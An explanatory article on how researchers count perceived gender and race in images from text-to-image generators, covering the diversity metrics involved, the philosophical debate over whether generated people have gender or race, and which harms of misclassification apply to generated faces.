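# Perceived gender and race in generated images of people: what diversity scores measure

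## How generated people are counted by gender and race

A text-to-image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written request, called the prompt. Given the prompt "a doctor", it will usually produce a picture of a person. This figure is called a *generated person*, and it does not show an actual individual unless the prompt names one. Since the early 2020s, researchers and companies have counted generated people by gender and race, because many generators return mostly white people, and for many occupations mostly men, when the prompt mentions neither gender nor race. A *diversity score* is a number computed from such a count.

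Suppose someone wants to know how diverse the doctors are in 100 generated pictures. They have to choose a prompt, generate the images, find the faces, label each face by gender and race, calculate the share of faces with each label, and compare those shares with a target.

### From the prompt to the labels

Most studies use prompts built from a template. *Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024), a survey of the field, gives the typical form as "a photo of" followed by a profession, an adjective or an activity. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) used one template each for occupations, places and surnames, with 50 entries per template, and sent every prompt to three generators 100 times. They also appended an instruction to produce a photorealistic portrait of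 exactly one person, facing the camera with a neutral expression, like an ID photo. This makes the faces easier to label, but the count then describes ID photos, which people who want a picture of a doctor don't normally ask for.

A single image is weak evidence. Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it* reports that a request for a photorealistic doctor produced a white man in his early fifties, but the whole test consisted of 22 images, and the article presents it only as an illustration. Even moderately sized batches are noisy. If a generator produced men and women with equal probability, their shares would still differ by chance, by an average of about 18 percentage points in batches of 20 images and about 8 points in batches of 100.

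Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, tested two generators, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and the openly available Stable Diffusion, and kept the first 50 images per prompt in which software detected a human. They excluded some prompts entirely because "a garbage collector" tended to produce garbage containers, photographers held cameras in front of their faces, and tax collectors came out as caricatures.

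For the labels there are two routes. Naik and Nushi paid three crowdworkers to judge the gender, race and age group of each generated person in their main test. If two of the three agreed, that became the label, and if all three differed, the image left the study as "unclear". The other route is an automatic classifier, and Wu and colleagues describe three common designs:

- a program trained to sort faces by gender;
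- a model such as CLIP, which measures how well a sentence fits an image, and which can compare "a photo of a woman" with "a photo of a man";
- a question-answering model that receives the image together with a question about the person's gender.

Mucher and colleagues sent each image to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and told it to classify the "apparent race/ethnicity" as exactly one of White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or Other.

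Labellers choose from a list of categories fixed beforehand. For gender, the list usually has two entries. In *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) found that only 6 of 36 papers looked beyond men and women. Lists for race vary more. Naik and Nushi used seven categories from FairFace, a widely used face classifier and photo collection: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. Merging or splitting categories can change a race score even when the images stay the same.

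### From the labels to a score

Suppose 70 of the 100 doctors are labelled male and 30 female. This split is realistic, since Naik and Nushi got the same percentages from DALL-E 2 with the prompt "person". Scoring it requires a target, and Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) identify two main candidates in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*. Under demographic parity, every group should have an equal share, whatever the profession's actual makeup. Under proportional representation, the shares should match an outside statistic such as a census or a labour survey. Naik and Nushi compared DALL-E 2's images with US labour statistics and found that the share of women was within 5 percentage points of the real one for only 8 of 43 occupations. They add that a match would not by itself make a generator fair, since the real distribution is biased too.

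Write p(g) for the share of images labelled as group g, q(g) for the target share, and n for the number of groups. The simplest score for two groups is the parity gap, the distance between their shares:

gap = |p(male) − p(female)| = |0.70 − 0.30| = 0.40

Entropy measures how uncertain one would be about the label of an image picked at random from the set:

H(p) = −Σ p(g) log₂ p(g) = 0.70 × 0.515 + 0.30 × 1.737 ≈ 0.88 bits

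The entropy of the labels is 0 when every image has the same label and reaches its maximum, log₂ n, when all n groups have equal shares. For two groups, the maximum is 1 bit. Dividing the entropy by log₂ n gives a score from 0 to 1 for any number of groups.

Entropy has no target other than equal shares. The Kullback-Leibler divergence accepts any target:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(g) log [p(g) / q(g)]

KL divergence is 0 when the shares in the images match the target, and it grows as the gap widens. When the target is equal shares, it equals log n − H, where n is the number of groups and H is the entropy, so it carries the same information as entropy but falls as entropy rises. Against that target, the 70/30 doctors score 0.12 bits, or 0.08 with the natural logarithms that *KG-FairDiff* (2026) uses. If the target were an invented profession of 60% men and 40% women, the same doctors would score 0.03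 bits.

Mucher and colleagues prefer the total variation distance, ½ Σ |p(g) − q(g)|. This one has a plain reading: it is the fraction of images that would need a different label for the set to hit the target. For the doctors that is 0.20 against equal shares and 0.10 against the invented profession. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, use a Fairness Score that runs the other way, with 1 as the best value:

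F = 1 − Σ |p(g) − 1/n| / [2(1 − 1/n)]

With two groups this is simply 1 minus the parity gap, here 0.60.

| Split of labels | Parity gap | Entropy (bits) | Divergence from equal shares (bits) | Total variation distance from equal shares | Fairness Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 70 / 30 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
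| 100 / 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

A reader who sees only one of these numbers can easily get the wrong impression. An entropy of 0.88 out of 1 and a gap of 0.40 describe the same hundred doctors, but only the entropy sounds close to balance. The problem gets worse with more groups. *EquiSteer* (2026) sets a target of 20% for each of five race classes and averages the five deviations from it, which gives 0.192 for uncorrected images from the generator SDXL. The total variation distance for those images is 0.48.

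The score also depends on whether researchers compute it for each prompt and then average, or pool all the images first. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports that prompts for individuals, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", gave 79% men and 21% women. The entropy of a 79/21 split is 0.74 bits, but OpenAI lists 0.27. OpenAI probably averaged over prompts, since it says that it computes class shares for images made from the same prompt. If half the prompts returned only men and the other half only women, the pooled entropy would be 1 bit, the maximum, but the average over prompts would be 0. Onoda and colleagues pool the images for their Fairness Score, while Mucher and colleagues also examine prompts one by one.

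OpenAI's addendum also reports the proportion of prompts that produce more than one gender in 20 attempts, which was 46%. This is a lenient test, because a prompt that yields one woman in 20 attempts on average will still pass it 64% of the time.

None of these formulas defines an acceptable score. Smith and colleagues use the term *target fairness* for studies that name an ideal and measure the distance to it, and *threshold fairness* for studies that also state how much distance is acceptable. They found far more studies that used target fairness.

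### Four sources of a label

So far "male" and "female" have been words attached to an image. They can come from four places:

- A *self-identified* attribute is the gender, race or ethnicity that a person states as their own.
- A *perceived* attribute is what an observer assigns from appearance.
- A *prompted* attribute is the group that the prompt named.
- A *classifier-assigned* label is the output of an automatic system.

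| Source of the label | Photograph of a real person | Image of a generated person |
|---|---|---|
| Self-identified | Yes, if someone asks the person | No |
| Perceived | Yes | Yes |
| Prompted | No | Only if the prompt names a group |
| Classifier-assigned | Yes | Yes |

For real people, the person's own answer has become the preferred standard. For most of the history of the US census, census takers decided a person's race, largely by looking, and households only began to fill in their own forms on a large scale in 1960. Under the 1997 federal standards for race and ethnicity data, self-reporting is the preferred method. An observer sees skin, hair and features, but race and ethnicity, as people use the words, also involve ancestry, family and community, which are hard to judge from a face. Mucher and colleagues note that Hispanic people can have any appearance. Gender raises the same difficulty,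 most obviously for transgender and non-binary people, whose gender a stranger may well guess wrong. A wrong label can also hurt the person who receives it.

The doctor prompt names no group, so generated doctors can be counted only by perceived or classifier-assigned labels. Wan and colleagues therefore read "gender" throughout this literature as perceived gender presentation, not identity. The target shares often come from census and labour-force data, for which people answer questions about themselves or members of their household. An audit that uses these targets therefore compares reported gender and race with labels based on appearance.

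When the prompt names a group, some researchers treat that group as the correct label. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) checks its classifiers this way, using prompts such as "a group of three Black women" to supply the label for every face. But the label a classifier assigns can differ from the one in the prompt. In the part of Naik and Nushi's test that used automatic labels, 60% of Stable Diffusion's images for "a male administrative assistant" were labeled female. The generator may have ignored the word "male", or the classifier may have misread the faces, and the percentage alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

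### Construct, reliability and validity

In measurement theory, a *construct* is the property someone wants to measure, as distinct from the resulting number. Intelligence, for example, is the construct that an IQ score is meant to measure. *Reliability* is the degree to which repeated measurements, or different raters, agree. *Validity* is the degree to which the measurement captures the construct. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high is reliable, but its reading is not a valid measure of weight.

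Reliability is easier to check than validity because it only takes a second rater. In Mucher and colleagues' study, two team members independently labelled the apparent race of 300 generated people and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.786, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. To check validity, researchers must first decide what the count is meant to measure. Suppose two annotators both label the same 30 generated doctors female. Their count is good evidence of the share of doctors whom viewers will take for women, provided that the annotators see faces much as other viewers do. But if the count is meant to measure something broader, such as how well the generator represents women in medicine, the annotators' agreement is not enough to show that it is valid. Smith and colleagues complain that researchers in the field often don't make this decision,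 and that papers use "bias" and "fairness" without clearly defining them.

### Where the scores go

The most common use is in audits, where an outside team compares several generators and publishes the differences. Some audits are meant to help particular buyers. Mucher and colleagues, for example, want schools and other public institutions to be able to consult such figures when they choose a system. In their comparison, the average distance from US census shares was 0.310 for Flux Schnell, 0.312 for Google's Imagen 4 Fast and 0.452 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo.

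Developers have also reported the scores in the documents that accompany new models. OpenAI's 2025 addendum compared the GPT-4o image generator with its predecessor, DALL-E 3, on gender, race and skin tone, and named more varied outputs and higher entropy as its "key metrics" for future work on gender. But neither OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 nor its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) gives a demographic distribution. Their evaluations mainly cover harmful images and how often the safeguards block them.

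The newest use is in training the generator. Onoda and colleagues use CLIP to score every image for each perceived race and gender category, and reward the generator when a batch contains a high-scoring image for each category.

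## Why generated people are said to have only perceived attributes

The argument that generated people have no gender or race beyond what viewers see in them is slightly older than today's text-to-image generators. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) studied which features of a face cause gender classifiers to fail. They needed faces that differed in a feature such as skin tone or hair length but matched in everything else. Photographs of real people rarely match that closely, so they generated the faces with StyleGAN2, a program that produces portraits. To count a classifier's errors, they also needed to know the correct gender of each face, but no real person existed who could report it.

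Their solution starts with emotion, which is a state of the body, a feeling, and an expression on the face. All three belong to the person who has the emotion, and Balakrishnan and colleagues call them *intrinsic*. An onlooker's report of the emotion is *extrinsic*, and face-analysis programs learn to predict such reports. A generated face has no person behind it, so they conclude that it has no intrinsic gender, ethnicity, age or emotion. People can still perceive these things in it, just as they see the Venus de Milo as female and Michelangelo's *David* as male, although both are marble. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore interpret a program's "gender" output for a picture as a prediction of what a casual observer would report.

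Written out in steps, the argument for "only perceived attributes" looks like this:

1. Intrinsic gender and race belong to persons, because they depend on a person's body, self-understanding or life.
2. No actual person stands behind the image of a generated person.
3. So a generated person has no intrinsic gender or race.
4. Viewers nevertheless perceive gender and race in the image.
5. So the only gender and race that a generated person has are the ones that viewers perceive.

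The claim that generated images show no actual person is safe, except that generators sometimes memorise a photograph from their training data and reproduce it, so the picture shows a real person whether or not the user intended it. It is also safe to say that viewers perceive gender and race in these pictures. The first step of the argument is more doubtful, because philosophers disagree about what gender and race depend on. The last step follows only if we also assume that nothing else, such as a story or a prompt, can give the figure a gender.

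Labels for generated people can still be wrong. A classifier that labels *David* female is wrong under Balakrishnan and colleagues' definition, because onlookers say he is male. Balakrishnan and colleagues treat the statistics of onlookers' reports as objective quantities because different observers gave consistent answers. Their definition also applies to photographs of real people, since a program given a photograph also has only the person's appearance to go on. Unlike a generated person, though, a real person may contradict the onlookers.

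Oddly, Balakrishnan and colleagues also list hair length among the attributes for which a generated face has no intrinsic ground truth. If the picture shows long hair, an observer who reports short hair has misread it, even though the hair belongs to no real person. Gender is different because the viewer infers it from what the picture shows, such as a jaw, a haircut and a collar.

### Luccioni's refusal to assign labels

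Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues write in *Stable Bias* (2023) that "fictive humans" have no inherent gender or ethnicity, only features that viewers interpret as social markers. Balakrishnan and colleagues had started from nearly the same premise, but they collected observers' labels and used them as the correct answers. Luccioni and colleagues decline to assign labels, calling the task "poorly-specified and poorly-motivated". In their view, gender and ethnicity are spectra along which people place themselves, and appearance can't determine where someone stands.

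Instead, they compare generated images with each other. They combined 17 phrases for ethnicity with four for gender ("man", "woman", "non-binary person" and plain "person") into 68 prompts for a photo portrait of someone at work. Three generators each produced ten images per prompt, for a total of 2,040. A model converted every image into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorted the images by similarity into 24 groups. They then generated images for 146 professions and checked which of the 24 groups each image resembled most.

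About 40% of the profession images were in a single cluster, which mostly held images from prompts for white men and for people of unspecified gender. Four clusters in which "woman" was a leading gender phrase together held 25.5%.

This avoids any statement about the gender of an individual picture. But Luccioni and colleagues still count images in the "woman" clusters as images of women when they compare the share of those images with the share of workers who report that they are women. In the fifth of professions with the most women, women make up 86.8% of US workers, but only 56.3% of DALL-E 2's images fell into those clusters.

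The clusters measure how closely a picture resembles the pictures that generators make when a prompt names a group. They also don't measure what viewers perceive, since the clustering uses no human raters. Resemblance to those pictures is a questionable measure if they are stereotyped, and Luccioni and colleagues themselves noticed many stereotypical Native American headdresses.

The two teams agree about the pictures but disagree about what "gender" means. Balakrishnan and colleagues separate gender identity from gender perception and say that they measure perception. Luccioni and colleagues think identity is what matters, and a generated person has none, so on their view there is no gender to label. Which team is right depends on what it takes to have a gender or a race.

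### Identity, social position and conferred status

Suppose first that gender is a matter of identity. The survey *Recent Work on Gender Identity and Gender* discusses a view called "gender identity first", on which someone is a woman only if she identifies as one. An attraction of this view is that others can gender a person correctly only with that person's consent. A generated person does not identify as anything, so on this view it has no gender, and Luccioni and colleagues' premise is true.

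However, the view has a well-known difficulty. In *Gender without Gender Identity* (2022), Barnes argues that some people with severe cognitive disabilities have no gender identity but still have genders, and that we should categorise them accordingly. If she is right, lacking a gender identity doesn't imply lacking a gender.

This doesn't directly show that the generated doctor has a gender, because the people Barnes has in mind have bodies, and families and carers who treat them as women or men. But it does mean that the no-person argument can't rest only on the lack of a self. Some philosophers respond to cases like Barnes's with a mixed rule, under which gender depends on identity for people who have a gender identity, and for everyone else on how other members of society think about them and treat them. A generated person has no identity, so under this rule their gender would depend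 on how others think about and treat them, and it would matter a great deal whether looking at a picture is a way of treating someone.

Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, defines gender by social position. In her account, someone is a woman if three conditions hold:

- people regularly observe or imagine her to have bodily features that they take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction;
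- the dominant ideology of her society marks people with these features for social positions that are in fact subordinate;
- the fact that she meets both conditions contributes to her actual subordination, whether economic, legal, political or of another kind.

A man is defined in the same way, except that the role in reproduction is a male's and the social position is privileged rather than subordinate. Similarly, a group becomes racialised when people take its members' bodily features, observed or imagined, as evidence of ancestry in some part of the world, and this helps to put those members in a subordinate or privileged position.

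Generated people can meet the first condition of Haslanger's definition without having bodies, because it covers features that are "observed or imagined". They fail the last condition, because nobody pays the generated doctor less than her colleagues or passes her over for promotion. So, on this definition, a set of 100 images that every viewer labels female contains no women, and the labels record at most one of the three conditions.

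The definition of race is a little looser, since it also covers cases where the features *would* play a role in someone's subordination or privilege. But the claim that a generated Black man would face racism if he walked into a certain shop is about a real man who looked like the picture.

Haslanger chose these definitions because she thinks we need the concepts of gender and race to fight injustice, and she explicitly allows other definitions for other purposes. Someone who audits an image generator may well have another purpose. Her definitions imply that the pictures show no women, which is of little use to an auditor who wants to know whom the pictures show.

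In *Future Genders?*, Haslanger writes that describing someone by race and gender places them in a framework of meaning and indicates which social norms apply to dealings with them, as well as describing their appearance. A viewer who calls the generated doctor "a woman" probably does this too, and brings expectations about women to the picture. A perceived attribute therefore includes more than visible features, even when there is nobody for the expectations to affect.

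A third account, from the philosopher Ásta, leaves more room for viewers by treating gender as a status that other people confer. In a review of her book *Categories We Live By*, Tsou explains this with Ásta's example of a baseball pitch, which becomes a strike when the umpire judges it to be one. The umpire is trying to track the ball's path and may get it wrong, but the pitch still counts as a strike. Ásta calls what people try to track the *base property*. According to an article from San Francisco State University, she treats race the same way, as a status people receive when others perceive them to have the base property for it.

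The base property, which people try to track when they assign someone a gender, can change with the setting. Ásta (2023), in *What are Sex and Gender*, describes a coder in San Francisco who is one of the guys at the office. In a heteronormative bar after work, the coder is neither a guy nor a gal. In the next bar the coder is a butch who should buy drinks for the femmes, and at a grandmother's birthday party the coder helps in the kitchen with the other women. People in these places may be tracking body parts, sex assignment, self-identification, presentation or a role in preparing food. A portrait of the coder would presumably get different labels in the four places, so even the perceived gender of a picture depends on the audience.

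As Ásta formulates the theory, a status consists of constraints and enablements on what someone can do in a context. Generated people don't do anything, so those labels would not give them a gender.

However, *Pitches and Paintings* (Drummond 2023) extends her theory from people to artefacts. Drummond argues that an object becomes an artwork when institutional authorities confer that status on it, and that it then gains new enablements and constraints. Something similar might apply to pictures. Once a photo agency files an image under "female doctors", customers can find it and use it in a brochure about women in medicine. But the status then belongs to the image, which has no gender. Drummond also thinks that only institutions can turn an object into an artwork, not the informal judgement of a community. If that also held for pictures, the casual observers on whom Balakrishnan and colleagues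 rely would lack the standing to confer a status.

The more useful part of Ásta's theory here is the base property, which is the property viewers are trying to track when they judge someone's gender. A generated person has no anatomy or self-identification, so every answer from viewers who try to work these out is false. Viewers can be correct if they judge how the figure presents, because the picture does contain clothes, hair and posture. "Perceived gender" covers both kinds of judgement, and most labelling tasks don't ask viewers which one they are making.

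### When recognition by others is enough

The philosopher Sparrow goes further in *Robotics has a race problem*, arguing that robots have race if people attribute race to them and respond accordingly. He starts from the social constructionist view that race is ultimately nothing more than how people respond to each other. On this view, he writes, "race exists wherever people recognize it", and it would cease to exist if people stopped recognising it in each other.

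There is some evidence that people attribute race to robots. In *Do robots have race?* (2020), Sparrow describes experiments he ran with Bartneck and colleagues. When asked, participants were willing to identify robots as belonging to different races. In a shooter bias test, where people have to decide quickly whether to shoot at a figure, participants also behaved as though robots had race. Sparrow acknowledges that the methods have drawn criticism and says that the question needs more research.

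Sparrow also answers the objection that a robot's race is only a metaphor. He argues that it is no more a metaphor than a robot's leg is, since people readily speak of robots' legs and heads even though these are made of metal and plastic.

Sparrow argues that a robot's race isn't just in people's heads. He holds that a robot has a race when most people who encounter it respond to it according to a racial schema, even if some don't. If the same were true of pictures, it would be a mistake to say that generated people have "only" perceived attributes. When two out of three crowdworkers call a generated person Black, they would be a small sample of the people whose responses make the figure Black.

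Sparrow's account of robots doesn't transfer straightforwardly to pictures, though, because some of his formulations are stricter than others. In *Do robots have race?* he writes that to have race is to be recognised as a member of a racialised group and also to recognise oneself as one. A robot that learns from how people treat it might eventually meet that condition, as he suggests, but a still image can't.

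Sparrow also requires that the perceived race affect people's behaviour in ways relevantly similar to how race affects relations between human beings. People talk to a robot, obey it or decline to trust it, but a reader who scrolls past a stock picture of a doctor doesn't interact with her in any comparable way. A generated face on a medical chatbot would be closer to the robot case. Sparrow treats whether people respond to robots in these ways as an empirical question, and it would be one for pictures too. Until someone shows that viewers respond to generated people in these ways, only his broadest formulation, that race exists wherever people recognise it, supports the claim that a generated doctor really has a race. He also concedes that robots lack some aspects of race, such as the lived experience of racism.

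### Whether the prompt fixes the figure's identity

Michelangelo's *David*, one of the statues that Balakrishnan and colleagues chose as examples, suggests that gender could also come from a story. The statue depicts the biblical David, who is a man, so a visitor who took it for a woman would be wrong even if every other visitor agreed. Likewise, if a novelist states that the narrator is a Korean woman, then she is one, even if most readers picture somebody else. Neither David nor the narrator needs a self or a social life outside the story to have these attributes.

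One could say that the prompt plays this role for a generated person. If the user writes "a woman doctor", the picture shows a woman doctor because the user, as its author, stipulated that. On this view, generated people can have a gender that no viewer perceives. Researchers who treat the prompt as the correct label when they test classifiers rely on something like this idea.

Some of the robots Sparrow discusses represent a particular person, such as Bina48, a talking head in the likeness of Bina Rothblatt. Rothblatt is African-American, and Sparrow argues that the robot must have her race, or it would fail to represent her. Other robots represent a type. Most sex robots, for example, represent a woman but no particular woman. The doctor from the prompt also represents a type, so one can check the picture only against the words of the prompt, not against a real person like Rothblatt or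 a biblical text.

A prompt is a request, and the generated image doesn't always match it. DALL-E 2 or Stable Diffusion can return a blue car when the user asks for a red one, and the prompt doesn't make that car red. If prompts determined every attribute they mention, no image could fail to match its prompt, and the people generated from prompts for male administrative assistants would all be men by definition, including those whom Naik and Nushi's classifier labelled female.

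It is also unclear whether words added by the system can determine a generated person's identity. Luccioni and colleagues note that OpenAI announced a technique in July 2022 to make DALL-E 2's images more diverse, and that many people suspected the technique added words to users' prompts. Suppose a user types "a doctor" and the system silently appends "Black woman". If the full prompt fixes the doctor's identity, she has a gender and race that the user didn't choose and can't look up, but if only the user's words count, the prompt leaves both open.

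Anyone who reads the novel can find the sentence about the Korean narrator, but a generated picture usually appears on a website or a slide without its prompt. Sparrow similarly calls designers' intentions "not determinative", because people may see a robot as white even if its engineers never thought about race. The prompt matters more when it, or something like it, accompanies the picture. In an illustrated story, for example, a caption can identify the doctor as Sam, who is non-binary, and the caption is then as much a part of the work as the picture.

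These objections don't rule out stipulation entirely, but they suggest that it works better for what a picture leaves open than for what it plainly shows. A caption that calls a blue car red doesn't make the car red. But a picture can't show whether a person has a certain gender identity, so it can't contradict a caption that states one.

Take the prompt "a photo of a non-binary person at work", and suppose that every viewer reads the resulting figure as a man. He, or they, has a short beard, a tie and a square jaw. The accounts above give different answers about the figure's gender:

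| What decides the figure's gender | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Self-identity | None | The figure doesn't identify with any gender |
| Social position (Haslanger) | None | The figure is neither subordinate nor privileged |
| Conferred status (Ásta) | None, unless pictured figures can hold a status | There is no behaviour to constrain or enable |
| Recognition by others (Sparrow's view of race, extended to gender) | Man | Every viewer recognises a man |
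| Stipulation by the prompt | Non-binary | The prompt says so, and nothing in the picture contradicts it |

If the picture appears with a caption, the stipulation view describes it most naturally. Many real non-binary people have beards and wear ties, and strangers take many of them for men. An illustrator who wants to show such a person has to draw someone viewers will take for a man. Without the prompt or a caption, viewers can't distinguish the picture from one generated from the prompt "a man at work", and it seems strained to say that it shows a non-binary person.

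The generators of early 2023 may have produced few pictures like this one. In the ten main clusters that Luccioni and colleagues describe, "non-binary" is a leading gender phrase alongside "woman" in three clusters and alone in one, but never alongside "man". Viewers would still have had trouble recording a non-binary identity. Balakrishnan and colleagues used a five-step scale from male to female because their observers could not reliably report anything beyond that dimension. The program that captioned Luccioni and colleagues' profession images never used the term "non-binary". The bearded figure would be counted as a man almost every time, even by someone who accepts that the prompt made the figure non-binary.

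### What the figure is and what a count can record

The claim that generated people have only perceived attributes can therefore mean two things. It can be a claim about the figures themselves, that they have no gender or race other than the one viewers perceive. Or it can be a claim about measurement, that researchers who label these pictures are recording perceived gender and race.

The claim that generated people have only perceived attributes is partly secure as a description of the figures. On any account, generated people have no self-identified gender. Stipulation doesn't change this, because Sam the doctor identifies as non-binary only in the story. The rest of the claim can be disputed in two ways. If Sparrow is right and his view extends to pictures, perceived race is simply race, and the figure lacks no fuller kind. If authors can stipulate a figure's gender, some figures have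 a fictional gender that viewers don't perceive. There is a different problem under Haslanger's definition, where a figure that viewers perceive as a woman meets one condition for being a woman but fails another. It is then misleading to say that the figure has a gender of any kind, perceived or not.

The measurement claim assumes much less. A prompt like "a doctor" doesn't specify gender or race, so only appearance is left to label, whichever account of gender is correct. The claim also fits Balakrishnan and colleagues' definition, which concerns what a program's output means and doesn't try to say what gender is.

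The claim that generated people have only perceived attributes applies only to pictures that come with no other information about the person. If a publisher commissions 30 illustrated characters with written biographies, it can count the non-binary characters by reading the biographies, and that count could differ from one based on the pictures alone.

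## Which harms of misclassification disappear and which remain

Most of the case against sorting people by appearance comes from research on how *automatic gender recognition*, software that guesses a person's gender from photographs, video or voice, affects real people. Some of the harms this research describes can't happen when a classifier mislabels a generated doctor, because the picture shows no real person, but others remain because they don't depend on the person in the picture.

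### What critics found for real people

*Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* (Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham, 2018) reports phone interviews with 13 transgender people, three of whom worked in technology. The interviewers asked about past experiences of misgendering (referring to someone by a gender that isn't theirs), then described possible uses of gender recognition software in marketing, security and robotics. None of the participants could think of a benefit to users.

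Seven participants expected misgendering by a machine to be worse than misgendering by a person, three expected it to be the same, and three expected it to be less bad. Those who thought it would be worse said that you can correct a person, or that a computer's classification looks objective and so hurts more. One of those who would mind less said she would conclude that the machine was stupid. Participants also feared that the software would out trans people at work, bar them from bathrooms and help governments track them.

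The trans people interviewed were reacting to imagined situations and didn't try the software. The interviews are good evidence of what these people fear and why, but not of how often those fears come true.

For *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) studied the people who build gender recognition software by reading 58 papers on the subject from seven leading publication venues. Of these papers, 94.8% treated gender as having two categories, 72.4% treated it as something a person can't change, and 60.3% treated it as a matter of the body. In one paper, the researchers suspected that a photograph tagged as female showed "a man in a wig". Keyes also read 12 papers that used such software to study people, mostly on social media, and none mentioned that trans people exist.

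Most of the harms in Keyes's paper are projected from systems that researchers proposed to build. One would alert an operator when someone of the "wrong" gender enters a bathroom. Keyes points out that the operator might call the police, and that people already call the police on trans people in bathrooms without such a system.

The error rates come from *How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019). The researchers collected 2,450 public Instagram photos whose owners had tagged them with one of seven gender hashtags, 350 for each, and ran them through commercial services. Averaged over four services, the label matched the hashtag for 98.3% of the photos tagged #woman, 97.6% of #man, 87.3% of #transwoman and 70.5% of #transman. Accuracy for #agender, #genderqueer and #nonbinary was necessarily 0%, because the services could only return male or female. The researchers kept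 only clear photos of a single face, so the services probably did worse on ordinary pictures. These results describe the services as they were in 2019.

VentureBeat's *A transgender AI researcher's nightmare scenarios for facial recognition software* reports that some ticket machines in Berlin used gender recognition to give women a discount for International Women's Day. A woman misclassified as a man would presumably have had to pay full price or dispute the classification.

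| Harm | Example | Does it need a real person who receives the label? |
|---|---|---|
| Misgendering | A billboard switches to adverts for dresses when a trans man walks past | Yes |
| Exposure | Software reveals to an employer that someone is trans | Yes |
| Denial of service | A bathroom alarm goes off when a trans woman enters | Yes |
| Surveillance | Cameras record the gender of passers-by without their consent | Yes |
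| Erasure | A count has no place for non-binary people | No |
| False lesson about identity | People come to believe that a face shows someone's gender | No |

### Harms that need someone to wrong

Misgendering hurts people because it contradicts what they know about themselves. Keyes cites research that links it to lower self-esteem and feeling more stigmatized. A generated person doesn't know anything about themselves that a label could contradict. Even if a caption says that Sam the doctor is non-binary, a classifier that outputs "male" mislabels a fictional character who can't be hurt by it.

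Exposure, denial of service and surveillance cannot harm a generated person, who exists only in a picture. Exposure requires a fact that someone has kept private, denial of service requires someone who wants to enter a place or buy something, and surveillance requires someone who moves around in the world and could have refused to be watched.

Keyes also objects on principle that better software wouldn't help. Gender recognition assigns people a gender from outside, but Keyes holds that their own knowledge of their gender takes priority. A more accurate system would still override them without asking. This objection is strong when the software classifies a real person, such as a commuter, but it assumes that there is someone whose word should count. If the no-person argument is right, there is no such person in a generated image of a doctor.

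The error rates don't apply to generated people either. When a service labels a real trans man female, it is wrong because he is a man, whatever strangers think. But if a generated person has exactly the same face and most viewers take that person for a woman, "female" is the correct perceived label. So the 70.5% figure for trans men doesn't measure how often a service will mislabel generated people. To measure that, an auditor needs to compare the service's labels with viewers' perceptions.

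### Harms that don't depend on the figure

Erasure works differently, because it happens to people for whom a count has no category. Suppose viewers would call 45 of 100 generated doctors women and 45 men, but couldn't place the other 10. A classifier with two labels has to label those 10 as women or men. If it splits them evenly, the result is 50/50 and the parity gap is 0. If the developer then retrains the generator, and five more obvious women and five more obvious men replace the 10 ambiguous figures, the diversity score stays the same even though the generator has stopped showing people who look androgynous.

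A third label would reveal the change. Hamidi and colleagues' participants doubted that more categories could fix gender recognition, since one can't infer anyone's identity from their presentation, however many categories there are. That is a good reason not to label a stranger's photograph "non-binary". It is a weaker objection to a label like "viewers disagree or can't tell", which describes how a generated figure looks, not its identity. Calling that label "non-binary" would again infer identity from appearance.

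Lists of races have the same gap. The five labels that Mucher and colleagues gave their classifier didn't include Middle Eastern, so it would have to give a generated doctor who looks Middle Eastern another label, presumably White or Other. If it labeled all such doctors White, a generator could replace them all with doctors who look European without changing the count.

The false lesson about identity also remains, and how much damage it does depends on who sees the labels and how the auditor words them. An auditor can write "viewers took 30% of the doctors for women" instead of "30% of the doctors were women", which implies that one can see who is a woman. But careful wording is easily lost. When Scheuerman and colleagues examined commercial services as a software developer would, they found that gender came as a ready-made property to build into an app, and that much of the context, sometimes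 including the classifier's uncertainty, could disappear in the process. Two of the people Hamidi and colleagues interviewed expected trans people to start judging themselves by the software's standards. People may accept the false lesson more readily from labels on generated faces than from labels on real ones, because a generated person can't say that the label is wrong.

Viewers who resemble the figure could also take a label personally. A woman with short hair and a heavy jaw might see a generated face much like hers captioned "male" in a published audit. Although the caption isn't about her, she may reasonably conclude that the software, and perhaps the auditor, would also label her male. This is a conjecture, since Hamidi and colleagues' participants talked about labels applied to themselves. The harm is also limited in practice, because viewers don't see most of the labels behind a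 diversity score. The risk is greater where labels appear next to pictures, for example in sample images or in the automatic descriptions that blind users hear.

### The people behind the classifier

Classifiers usually learn from labelled photographs of real people. Misclassification can harm those people in the ordinary sense, even if the classifier is later used only on generated faces. They may also have had no say in how their photographs were used. Hamidi and colleagues describe a face dataset that researchers built from transgender people's online videos without their knowledge or consent. Papers that used such data discussed hormone therapy as a possible means of disguise. IBM's "Diversity in Faces", a collection of public photographs, led to a lawsuit under an Illinois law that requires written consent for the use of biometric data.

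An audit of generated images benefits from these wrongs, though it doesn't repeat them. Auditors who ask for classifiers that better recognise under-represented groups also give developers a reason to collect more labelled faces from those groups.

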